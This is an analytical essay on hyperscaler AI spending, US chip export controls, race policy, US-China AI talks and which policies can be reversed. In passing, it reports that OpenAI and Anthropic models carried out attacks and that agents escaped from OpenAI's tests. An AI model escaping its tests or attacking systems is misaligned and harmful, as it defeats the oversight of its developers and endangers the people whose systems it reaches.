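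Only part of the money went to AI. In 2021 Amazon put just under 40% of its capital expenditure into computing infrastructure and more than half into warehouses and transport. By 2025 its cloud business, AWS, accounted for 72% of its capital expenditure. The credit research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75% of the companies' 2026 spending is for AI, according to Silicon Canals.

### Spending against its old trend

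Combined spending grew from about $29 billion in 2015 to $159 billion in 2022, or about 27% a year. Four more years at that rate would have brought it to about $420 billion in 2026. The midpoint of the companies' guidance is $730 billion, so about $310 billion, or 42%, of their planned spending is above the old trend.

The companies' spending did not pass that trend until 2025. It was $48 billion below the trend in 2023, the first full year of the surge, and $8 billion below in 2024. From 2023 to 2026, the companies will have spent about $1.55 trillion, compared with $1.21 trillion on the trend. The cumulative excess is about $340 billion, or 22% of the total spent. The cumulative figure is better for judging how much computing equipment exists, since most of what the companies bought in 2024 is still running.

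Other reasonable baselines give different figures. A least-squares fit through all the complete years up to 2022 projects $483 billion for 2026, which cuts the excess to 34%. Growth had slowed to 21% a year between 2019 and 2022, and extending that rate gives $346 billion and an excess of 53%. A straight line from 2015 to 2022 reaches only $234 billion, making more than two thirds of this year's spending excess, but few growing industries add the same number of dollars every year.

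The main estimate is probably a little low. About $40 billion of the 2022 total was Amazon's spending outside AWS, after a burst of warehouse building during the pandemic. The estimate extends the trend as if that boom would have continued, but Amazon had already ended it. A baseline for data centres alone would start lower and leave more of the current spending unexplained.

Measuring from 2023, by contrast, exaggerates the acceleration, because spending was weak that year. Epoch AI calculates that spending by the four companies and Oracle grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. For the four companies alone, growth to 2026 is 67% a year measured from 2023 and 46% a year measured from 2022. Even 46% is far above the earlier 27%, so growth did speed up, though less sharply than it appears to in a chart that begins with GPT-4.

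### Did training compute bend too?

More spending brings dangerous capability closer only if some of it leads to better frontier models. One way to check is to look at the compute used to train them. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown fourfold a year. Their 2024 update estimated growth of four to five times a year up to May 2024. Training compute therefore grew at about the same rate before and after ChatGPT's release.

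The 2024 estimate is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, because it ends before the companies' spending rose above its own trend. The spending that could have made training compute grow faster than its trend came in 2025 and 2026.

If growth in training compute still hasn't sped up by the end of 2026, the extra money may have gone to other uses or bought less than it once would have. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, since cloud companies also need chips to run existing models for customers and to serve advertisements. *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24* describes chip prices as unusually high because of Nvidia's market power, and Meta partly blamed component costs when it raised its 2026 spending guidance. The surge would then have enlarged the AI industry without doing much to advance the frontier.

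Alternatively, developers may have needed the extra money just to keep training compute growing at its earlier rate. Fourfold annual growth multiplies training compute by 256 over four years, but the four companies' spending rose only about 4.6-fold between 2022 and 2026. The remaining factor of about 56 would have to come from better chips, longer training runs and frontier developers using a larger share of the world's chips. That share can't rise indefinitely, and Epoch AI argues that the whole build-out would have to speed up for scaling to continue. Growth in training compute might therefore have slowed without the surge, in which case the surge caused acceleration even though the growth rate didn't change.

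The second explanation becomes more plausible with each year of rapid growth, but the effect has a limit. If the four companies had kept to their old trend, their 2026 spending would be about 58% of what it is. If the largest training runs had shrunk in proportion, they would use a little over half their present compute. That cut would be substantial, but much smaller than the usual yearly growth in training compute.

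### Announced projects and working ones

Stargate, the best-known project of the boom, is mostly outside the four companies' accounts. Donald Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, the day after his inauguration. Its backers, which Voronoi lists as SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle, said they would invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. By September 2025 they had named sites with almost 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, towards a goal of 10. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

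Much less capacity was running a year later. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, so no single Stargate site can have been larger. Stargate's total across its several sites could have been higher, but its headline figure is a poor guide to how much capacity OpenAI can use now.

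The capital expenditure series leaves out most of the cost of two data centres that Meta is having built for its own use in Louisiana and Texas. Fitzgerald puts their expected cost at $41 billion. Meta has committed to pay 20% of that, about $8 billion, while outside investors supply the rest. Meta will then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029, and book the rent as an operating expense.

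Companies usually sign contracts after announcing a project and before paying for it. By the end of September 2026, Google had spent $132 billion on capital projects that year. It had also promised suppliers $924 billion in future purchases and had $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments are firmer than announcements, but they run for several years and include energy and inventory that Google will resell.

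The companies' yearly guidance has been more reliable than project headlines, and when wrong it has been too low rather than too high. Early in 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta together forecast about $243 billion for the year, but they spent $298 billion, 23% more. For 2026, combined guidance from these three and Microsoft rose from just over $640 billion in January to as much as $745 billion in July, then fell a little in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity to Microsoft.

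Stargate's $500 billion therefore belongs with the investment pledges made at summits and shouldn't be added to the four companies' spending. Adding it could also count the same chips twice, because the companies rent from one another. Microsoft, for instance, has spent billions renting computing capacity from Oracle and smaller firms. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

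### Running out of cash

For years the four companies paid for data centres from their profits and had plenty left. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

Epoch AI had roughly predicted this from the trends up to March. The cash that the four companies and Oracle earned from operations was growing 23% a year, while their cash spending on equipment and buildings was growing 70%. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta reached that point earlier than their own trends implied, although Alphabet also paid a European fine that quarter and bought inventory for its chip sales.

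The companies are still profitable. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, so profits can grow while cash runs out. But a company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* forecast about $93 billion of bond sales by the largest builders, and possibly more. It also forecast that capital expenditure would reach 54% of sales at Meta and 46% at Alphabet. Lenders have been willing so far. When Google offered a 100-year bond, investors sought ten times the amount on sale.

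When a company funds its capital spending from its own profits, a few executives can build as much as they like, and their views about AGI could decide how much that is. Once the company needs outside money, they also have to persuade lenders and shareholders, who want to know when they will get their money back. FactSet (2026) found that analysts expected capital spending to grow fastest in 2026 and more slowly afterwards, though they had repeatedly raised their estimates. The companies have told investors to expect a further increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend a trillion dollars that year.

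### What investors were responding to

Product revenue explains much of the spending. Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*, reports that Microsoft's AI products were earning more than $37 billion a year by spring 2026 and that Google's cloud customers had signed contracts for over $460 billion of future services. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, also seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

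Current AI revenue still doesn't cover capital spending. Microsoft spent almost $31 billion on capital projects in the quarter when its AI revenue passed an annual rate of $37 billion. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that analysts could not yet connect the investments to appreciable returns. The companies are therefore betting on future sales. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that AWS could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years.

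Some of the demand also depends on the beliefs of other investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the cloud companies' biggest customers, and they pay partly with money raised from shareholders. Even if those shareholders invested because they expect AGI, Microsoft or Google records the payments as ordinary cloud revenue, so revenue figures are a less reliable test of motive than they appear.

Spending in 2023 is more useful evidence, because attention to AI was very high that year and most of the companies had little AI revenue. Only Microsoft, which ran the data centres behind ChatGPT, raised its capital expenditure sharply, by 45%. Google's rose by 2%, Meta's fell by about 12%, and AWS cut its spending for the first time, by 10%. If alarm about extinction or excitement about AGI were enough to make a company build, it should have raised spending at all four.

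Delay could explain part of this pattern, as it could for the laws of 2024. Platformonomics notes that Google's construction did not speed up noticeably until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. But slow construction alone can't easily explain why AWS and Meta cut spending. Microsoft's later decisions also look commercial. In late 2024 it slowed construction and gave up leases while renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI, then reversed course within months.

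Another possible motive is fear of falling behind a competitor. *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24* attributes the rise in spending to "a mix of hype and fear of missing out", and Silicon Canals reports that Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, sees investing too little as the greater danger. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) describes the companies as trying to dominate the market for AI tools. A company can have this fear without believing in AGI. Google has an obvious reason to worry that chatbots will replace its search engine, which earned $63 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

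Executives rarely express belief in AGI on earnings calls. Fitzgerald counts how often they say "superintelligence", and in October 2026 he found no mentions on Amazon's or Google's calls. Meta told investors that its AI model, Muse, would become profitable as it got cheaper to run. What executives tell shareholders, like the San Francisco Fed's finding about cloud demand, is weak evidence of their motives.

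Outside them, Meta provides the best evidence for the AGI motive. It has no large cloud business to pay for its data centres, yet it wants "industry-leading levels of compute". Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company through his voting shares, said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence was the greater risk. This fits Karnofsky's mechanism, and one man acting on such a belief can direct more money than the combined budgets of all the world's AI safety institutes. However, Zuckerberg may have come to this belief by watching his rivals' models improve, in which case he would have held it without anyone's essay or warning.

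### The sell-off of October 2026

Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that after the October results Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Both companies had missed revenue and earnings forecasts and had negative free cash flow. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its cloud business grew 48% and it spent less than analysts had expected.

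Three share prices over two days can't show whether investors punished negative cash flow, because several other things happened at once. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled, and much of the worry was about search, which grew 12% when analysts expected 15%. Amazon had also disappointed investors with its advertising sales and holiday forecast.

The reaction makes one strong version of the AGI explanation unlikely. An investor who expected Google to build AGI within a few years and profit enormously from it would be unlikely to sell because search growth was three percentage points too low. The typical shareholder seems to value these companies mainly by their sales. The reaction is weaker evidence of what the executives believe, and Amazon and Google both repeated their spending plans in the same results.

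### The share due to AGI-stakes attention

Because the motives are so mixed, any estimate has to be a range, starting with Meta. If Meta's spending had grown from $32 billion in 2022 at the group's old rate of 27%, it would have reached about $84 billion in 2026. Its guidance is about $140 billion, so Meta accounts for about $56 billion of the group's $310 billion in spending above the old trend.

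At the low end, if AGI-stakes attention explains a quarter of Meta's excess and none of the other three companies', it accounts for $14 billion, or about 5% of the total excess. At the high end, if it explains all of Meta's excess and a fifth of the rest, partly through AI developers that pay their cloud bills with money from believers in AGI, it accounts for about $107 billion, or 35%. A reasonable central guess is 15%, because the spending of 2023 and the October sell-off both point towards commercial motives.

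| Estimate | Share of the $310 billion excess | Share of all 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2% |
| Central | 15% | 6% |
| High | 35% | 15% |

Other definitions of the surge give very different answers. If the surge includes ChatGPT's success as a product, it could explain nearly all of the excess. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research, quoted by CIO Dive, dates the jump in spending to the launch of ChatGPT, when "AI fever took hold". If the surge includes only deliberate warnings, it probably explains almost none of the excess, since no public record links any company's building plans to the pause letter or the extinction statement.

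More of Stargate and Colossus 2 than of the four companies' spending should be attributed to the surge. OpenAI presented Stargate as a step towards AGI and a way to secure American leadership, and xAI also set out to build AGI. But the founders held their beliefs before the surge, so it only made funders easier to find.

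## Export controls, race policy and talks with China

By the time Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, the US government had been restricting China's access to the same kind of chips for more than two years. The first of these export controls came before ChatGPT, and the government later loosened several of them, so the controls did not tighten steadily as attention to AGI grew.

### The chip controls in order

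The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issues the rules. The table lists the main changes and the reasons officials gave for them.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to sell China the strongest AI chips and some chip-making tools | China could use them for weapons, military planning and surveillance | Tighter |
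| October 2023 | New limits catch chips that Nvidia had designed to escape the first rule | The same | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion rule" extends licensing to most of the world and to the weights of the strongest closed models | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China its H20 chip | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer | Tighter |
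| May 2025 | The government says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | The rule would burden companies and offend friendly countries | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government promises licences for the H20 | Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS will consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | American leadership in AI benefits national security | Looser |
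| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence to supply foreign data centres that rent out many chips to Chinese companies | Companies were getting round the existing limits | Tighter |

Nvidia had avoided the 2022 rule by selling Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection-speed test with one based on total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. The main limit was a TPP of 4,800. The licence requirement still covered all of China, not just its military (National Law Review, 2023).

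The diffusion rule, issued in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, let close allies buy chips freely and capped the number that most other countries could have. Countries that accepted security conditions could get the best American models and large clusters of chips, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule.

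The government reversed its policy on the H20 in about three months. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the 2023 limits, and said in April 2025 that the new licence requirement could cost it $5.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

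The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires sellers to show that exports to China will not delay orders from American customers, and requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips. It also limits shipments of each chip to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Americans had bought 200,000 H200s, up to 100,000 could go to China. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 29 days.

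The same rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. But it could still rent chips in Malaysia that somebody else owned, a practice the November 2026 rule restricts. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the rate used above, that many chips would take almost 13 months to reach even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations, so the limit is far below what a developer needs for frontier training.

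The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Days after BIS issued it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Licensed H200 sales remained possible.

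### Did the controls simply harden?

In the table, all three changes under Biden tightened the controls, but three of the five under Trump loosened them. The H200 rule covers chips with a TPP of up to 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit. The best American chips also improved over those years, so China gained less relative to American buyers than the figure suggests.

Officials have cited American leadership as a reason both to sell chips to China and to withhold them, so it is weak evidence of their motives. In the H200 rule, BIS argued that case-by-case sales were necessary to ensure the benefits of that leadership. The loosening also suggests that the government isn't convinced AGI will decide who holds power, since a government that believed this would probably not sell its main rival a hundred thousand powerful chips for the sake of Nvidia's revenue or a trade deal. Some officials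 may sincerely believe that dependence on American chips will weaken China's own chip industry, but they could believe that without holding any view about AGI.

The tightening of November 2026 also has a more ordinary explanation than alarm about AGI. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes pressure from Congress and a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as evidence of a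 split within the government. It adds that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, which could help a company that challenges the rule in court.

The October 2022 controls predate the surge, so they belong to the baseline. Attention to the stakes of AGI probably deserves no more than 10% of the credit or blame for most of the later controls. The diffusion rule is the main exception, because few officials would have tried to control the weights of closed models unless they expected those models to become very powerful. But the government never enforced that control, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule deleted it.

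### A brake as well as a spur

Chip controls are part of the rivalry with China, but their direct effect is to slow AI development there. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A critic of the surge who counts every chip control as acceleration is therefore wrong about at least part of the effect.

How much export controls help depends on whether the goal is to delay the first dangerous model or the first Chinese one. Suppose an American company would build the first dangerous model in January 2028 and a Chinese company would follow a year later. If controls delay the Chinese company by six months, the first dangerous model still arrives in January 2028. The American company gains six more months in which it could slow down and test its model without losing its lead, but nothing requires it to. Controls can also lead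 China to spend more on its own chips, which would shorten the delay over time.

Export controls were built for competition with China, but they can also hold back American developers. When the government applied them to Mythos and Fable, they acted as a check on an American company.

### From military use to winning the race

The first official reasons for the controls were mostly military. BIS argued in 2022 that AI chips would help China design weapons and make battlefield decisions faster. But three weeks before the rule came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already described a broader aim when he said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A national commission on AI had warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States. Both statements came before ChatGPT, so the policy of staying ahead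 was not a result of the surge in attention to AI.

AGI entered the official argument in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI its top recommendation. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had made a similar case five months earlier. The resemblance suggests influence, though it would take documents or testimony to show that the essay persuaded the commissioners. Attention to AGI deserves nearly all the credit for the recommendation, because a commission unaware of AGI could not have proposed a race to reach it. Congress did not set up the programme. In November 2025 Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that effort uses AI to speed up scientific research, and AGI is not its stated goal.

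The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, made competition the basis of policy. It described a race for "global dominance" that would bring the winner economic and military benefits. The plan called for faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI systems to allies. Although it was the clearest statement of race policy, it also gave governance some support by calling for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and assigning CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

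Later officials kept this language. In April 2026 Bessent praised Mythos as a step that would keep America ahead (Miami Herald, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In May he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The administration now calls all AI "SI", or super intelligence, so Trump may have meant the AI industry in general.

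The change is therefore clearer in speeches and plans than in the rules. Holland & Knight quotes the November 2026 rule's aim of stopping foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten national security, a reason BIS could have given in 2022. A fair guess is that attention to the stakes of AGI accounts for about 30% of race policy since 2023. The share is no higher because rivalry with China and the industry's lobbying against regulation would have pushed policy the same way without that attention.

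Bessent's case for speed also conflicts with the fact that the best-documented AI attacks of 2026 came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests. Frudd quotes him saying that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that American companies at the frontier are the best defence. Faster American development might improve defences against Chinese systems, but it would also produce more powerful versions of the American models that escaped.

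### Why a larger prize feeds a race

Economists often use a model by Gordon Tullock in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. One rival spends x while the others together spend Y. Its expected gain is Vx/(x + Y) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all the rivals choose the same amount, Y equals (n − 1)x, and the solution is:

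x = (n − 1)V/n²

With two rivals, each spends a quarter of the prize, or $100 billion if the prize is worth $400 billion. If an essay convinces both that the prize is worth $800 billion, each spends $200 billion and still has an even chance of winning. Adding a third rival to the original contest lowers each one's spending to about $89 billion but raises the total from $200 billion to about $267 billion.

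Attention may also convince only one side that the prize is larger. If Washington believes it is worth $800 billion while Beijing still values it at $400 billion, Washington spends about $178 billion in the model and Beijing about $89 billion. Total spending rises by a third even though Beijing spends slightly less. A real government might respond to a rival's build-up by raising its own estimate of the prize. If Beijing raised its estimate to match Washington's, each would spend $200 billion.

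In this model, each side's effort depends on the gap between winning and losing. Suppose there is an even chance that the winner's AI turns on everybody, whoever wins. Both sides would then be equally badly off half the time, which halves the expected gap and their effort. A side that learns the prize is twice as large and also comes to believe in this danger makes no more effort than before. This is close to Karnofsky's point that warnings should explain how an AI could turn on its makers. The argument fails if each side thinks only its rival's AI would be dangerous, because losing then looks worse and each has more reason to hurry.

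The formula omits safety and puts no limit on what rivals can spend, though real companies run out of cash. It shows which way a larger prize pushes a race, but not how many months of acceleration followed from any essay or speech.

### When publicity makes a race safer

Attention to AI also spreads information about how capable each competitor is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models how this affects safety. In the model, two companies or states start with different levels of capability. Each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and every unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing.

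Two other quantities determine how hard they race. "Enmity" measures how bad it is to see the rival win safely, from 0 (just as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). "Decisiveness" measures how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. A race is decisive if everyone knows that more compute will work, and less decisive if success depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

An earlier model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, assumes the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. If both sides know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At the same enmity, it chooses complete safety if its lead is 0.9 and none if it has no lead.

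Emery and colleagues found that publicity has two opposite effects when luck also matters. Rivals who learn they are far apart can relax, because cutting corners would hardly change the result, but those who learn they are almost level cut corners to get ahead. Averaged over all possible gaps, publicity makes the race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In one simulation, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness rose above about 6. Higher enmity made the race more dangerous whatever the rivals knew.

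The paper suggests that a race driven by scaling up known methods would be highly decisive, which makes publicity about close rivals a concern for today's AI. In the paper's model, public tests that show Chinese AI trailing should let American developers spend more on safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other, and launched new models on the same day in September 2026, so publicity about their results is more likely to do harm.

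Race rhetoric influences behavior mainly by raising enmity, or how bad each side thinks it is to lose to the other. The paper quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Trump's "whoever wins SI wins" implies much the same about how bad it is to lose. Companies or officials who believe this are likely to accept more risk even when they know they have a comfortable lead.

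The model assumes that everyone knows what makes an AI safe and can buy more safety at a fixed price. Real developers don't know this, and a test result can reveal a danger as well as a lead over rivals. For example, the news that agents had escaped from OpenAI's tests revealed something about OpenAI's capability to its rivals, but also gave them a reason to check their own AI models.

### The talks of 2026

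American and Chinese officials negotiated about AI while their governments continued to compete. At the Beijing summit in May, they discussed guardrails and a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder. Bessent argued that Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. If he was right, the American lead helped produce cooperation, but he was also defending his government's policy.

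Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in September. The White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

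The channel could improve governance by letting a foreign government learn of a dangerous model that a developer would rather keep quiet about. Its value depends on each government knowing about incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, so Washington could not have warned Beijing sooner unless someone else had told the US government.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that he called the frequency of the leaders' meetings historic. The information model gives some confidence in sharing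 test methods, because doing so can improve safety without revealing who is ahead. Sharing the scores would be riskier if they were close.

BIS issued its rule on remote access the following week, just before Trump flew to Asia. His meeting with Xi in Shenzhen still went ahead on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026; The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). In the same interview, he said the agreement was separate from the AI race and had "nothing to do with competition".

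VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which is more general and does not mention the military. Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear, because he spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks a single target might be prohibited under the first phrase but allowed under the second.

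In an earlier, narrower but firmer promise, Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. Neither understanding provides for inspections, but other governments can at least quote a published text when they suspect a breach.

The American military is also preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd. Two bills from Senator Mark Kelly that would preserve human judgment and accountability in warfare have not passed. Kitsch Liao, an expert on China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He thinks the United States and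 China still need concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which would help them define which decisions a human has to make.

Attention to the stakes of AGI probably deserves about half the credit for the 2026 talks. Alarm over Mythos and the summer's break-ins gave both governments a reason to want an incident channel, while the trade truce gave Trump and Xi several occasions to meet. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

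## Which gains and which accelerations can be undone

Trump and Xi published no text of their Shenzhen agreement, so either could drop it without admitting that anything had changed. The data centres built in the same years are harder to get rid of. This difference supports an argument against the attention surge. A government can repeal a rule in a day, but companies can't undo their spending on AI, and researchers can't unlearn what they have found out. If that is right, a surge that produced equal amounts of governance and acceleration would still do harm in the end, because only the acceleration would last.

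### The economics of choices that can't be reversed

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the theory behind this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked when a society should develop a natural area that it can't restore afterwards. Suppose a dam would bring in $10 million, and the valley it floods is worth either nothing or $18 million, with equal chances. The expected loss is $9 million, so building now brings an expected gain of $1 million. If a survey next year will show what the valley is worth, the government can wait for the result and build only if the valley proves worthless, for an expected gain of $5 million. Waiting is worth more because a government that has already flooded the valley can't act on the survey.

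Applied to AI, the argument favours strict rules at first, because legislators can repeal rules that prove unnecessary, but nobody can take back a dangerous capability that arrived before the safeguards. People who want AI sooner can reply that delay also does permanent harm, for example when a patient dies waiting for a new medicine.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can't recover its money should want more than a bare expectation of profit before it builds, so irreversibility by itself discourages investment. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and is worth building only if it will earn $3 billion a year. If revenue falls to $1.5 billion, nobody will build another, but the owner will keep this one open because it still earns more than it costs to run.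 A collapse of enthusiasm for AGI would therefore stop new construction long before it closed existing data centres.

### Why some rules outlast the alarm

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs, a critic of big government, argued that the American government grew during wars and depressions and afterwards shrank only part of the way back. This ratchet works in favour of rules. For example, Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War, and Biden based his reporting duty on it in 2023.

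Research on "policy feedback", which Paul Pierson reviewed in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), helps explain why some policies are hard to undo. A new policy gives some people an income or a benefit, and they organise to defend it. Eric Patashnik found in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that American reforms lasted when they changed which groups had power and led companies to invest on the assumption that the reform would stay. The compulsory audits in Illinois could work this way, because audit firms will hire staff for them and won't want to lose the business.

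Acceleration also creates people who defend it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its new shareholders have a reason to dislike pauses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that the company warned them a pause could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

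Counts of government agencies give mixed support to Higgs. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations from 1923 still existed in 1973, but its sample left out agencies that opened and closed between those dates. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 were gone by 1997, and that agencies were most at risk when their political opponents took power. An institute that a president creates during an alarm is more like the agencies Lewis studied than those Kaufman counted.

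### What survived to December 2026

The table lists the main governance measures of the surge, with two company promises at the end.

| Measure | Adopted | State in December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report large training runs | October 2023 | Repealed | Lasted less than 15 months |
| AISI | November 2023 | Kept | New name, funding promised until 2030 |
| CAISI | November 2023 | Weakened | Survived a change of president but stopped publishing assessments of American models |
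| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | Kept | Two full editions |
| Colorado's law on AI decisions | May 2024 | Weakened | Replaced by a milder law |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | Kept | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | August 2024 | Delayed | Now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US licences for exporting closed model weights | January 2025 | Repealed | Never enforced |
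| SB 53, California | September 2025 | Kept | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | Weakened | Penalties cut by 90% before the start date |
| SB 315, Illinois | July 2026 | Kept | Starts in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Withdrawn | Replaced in February 2026 |
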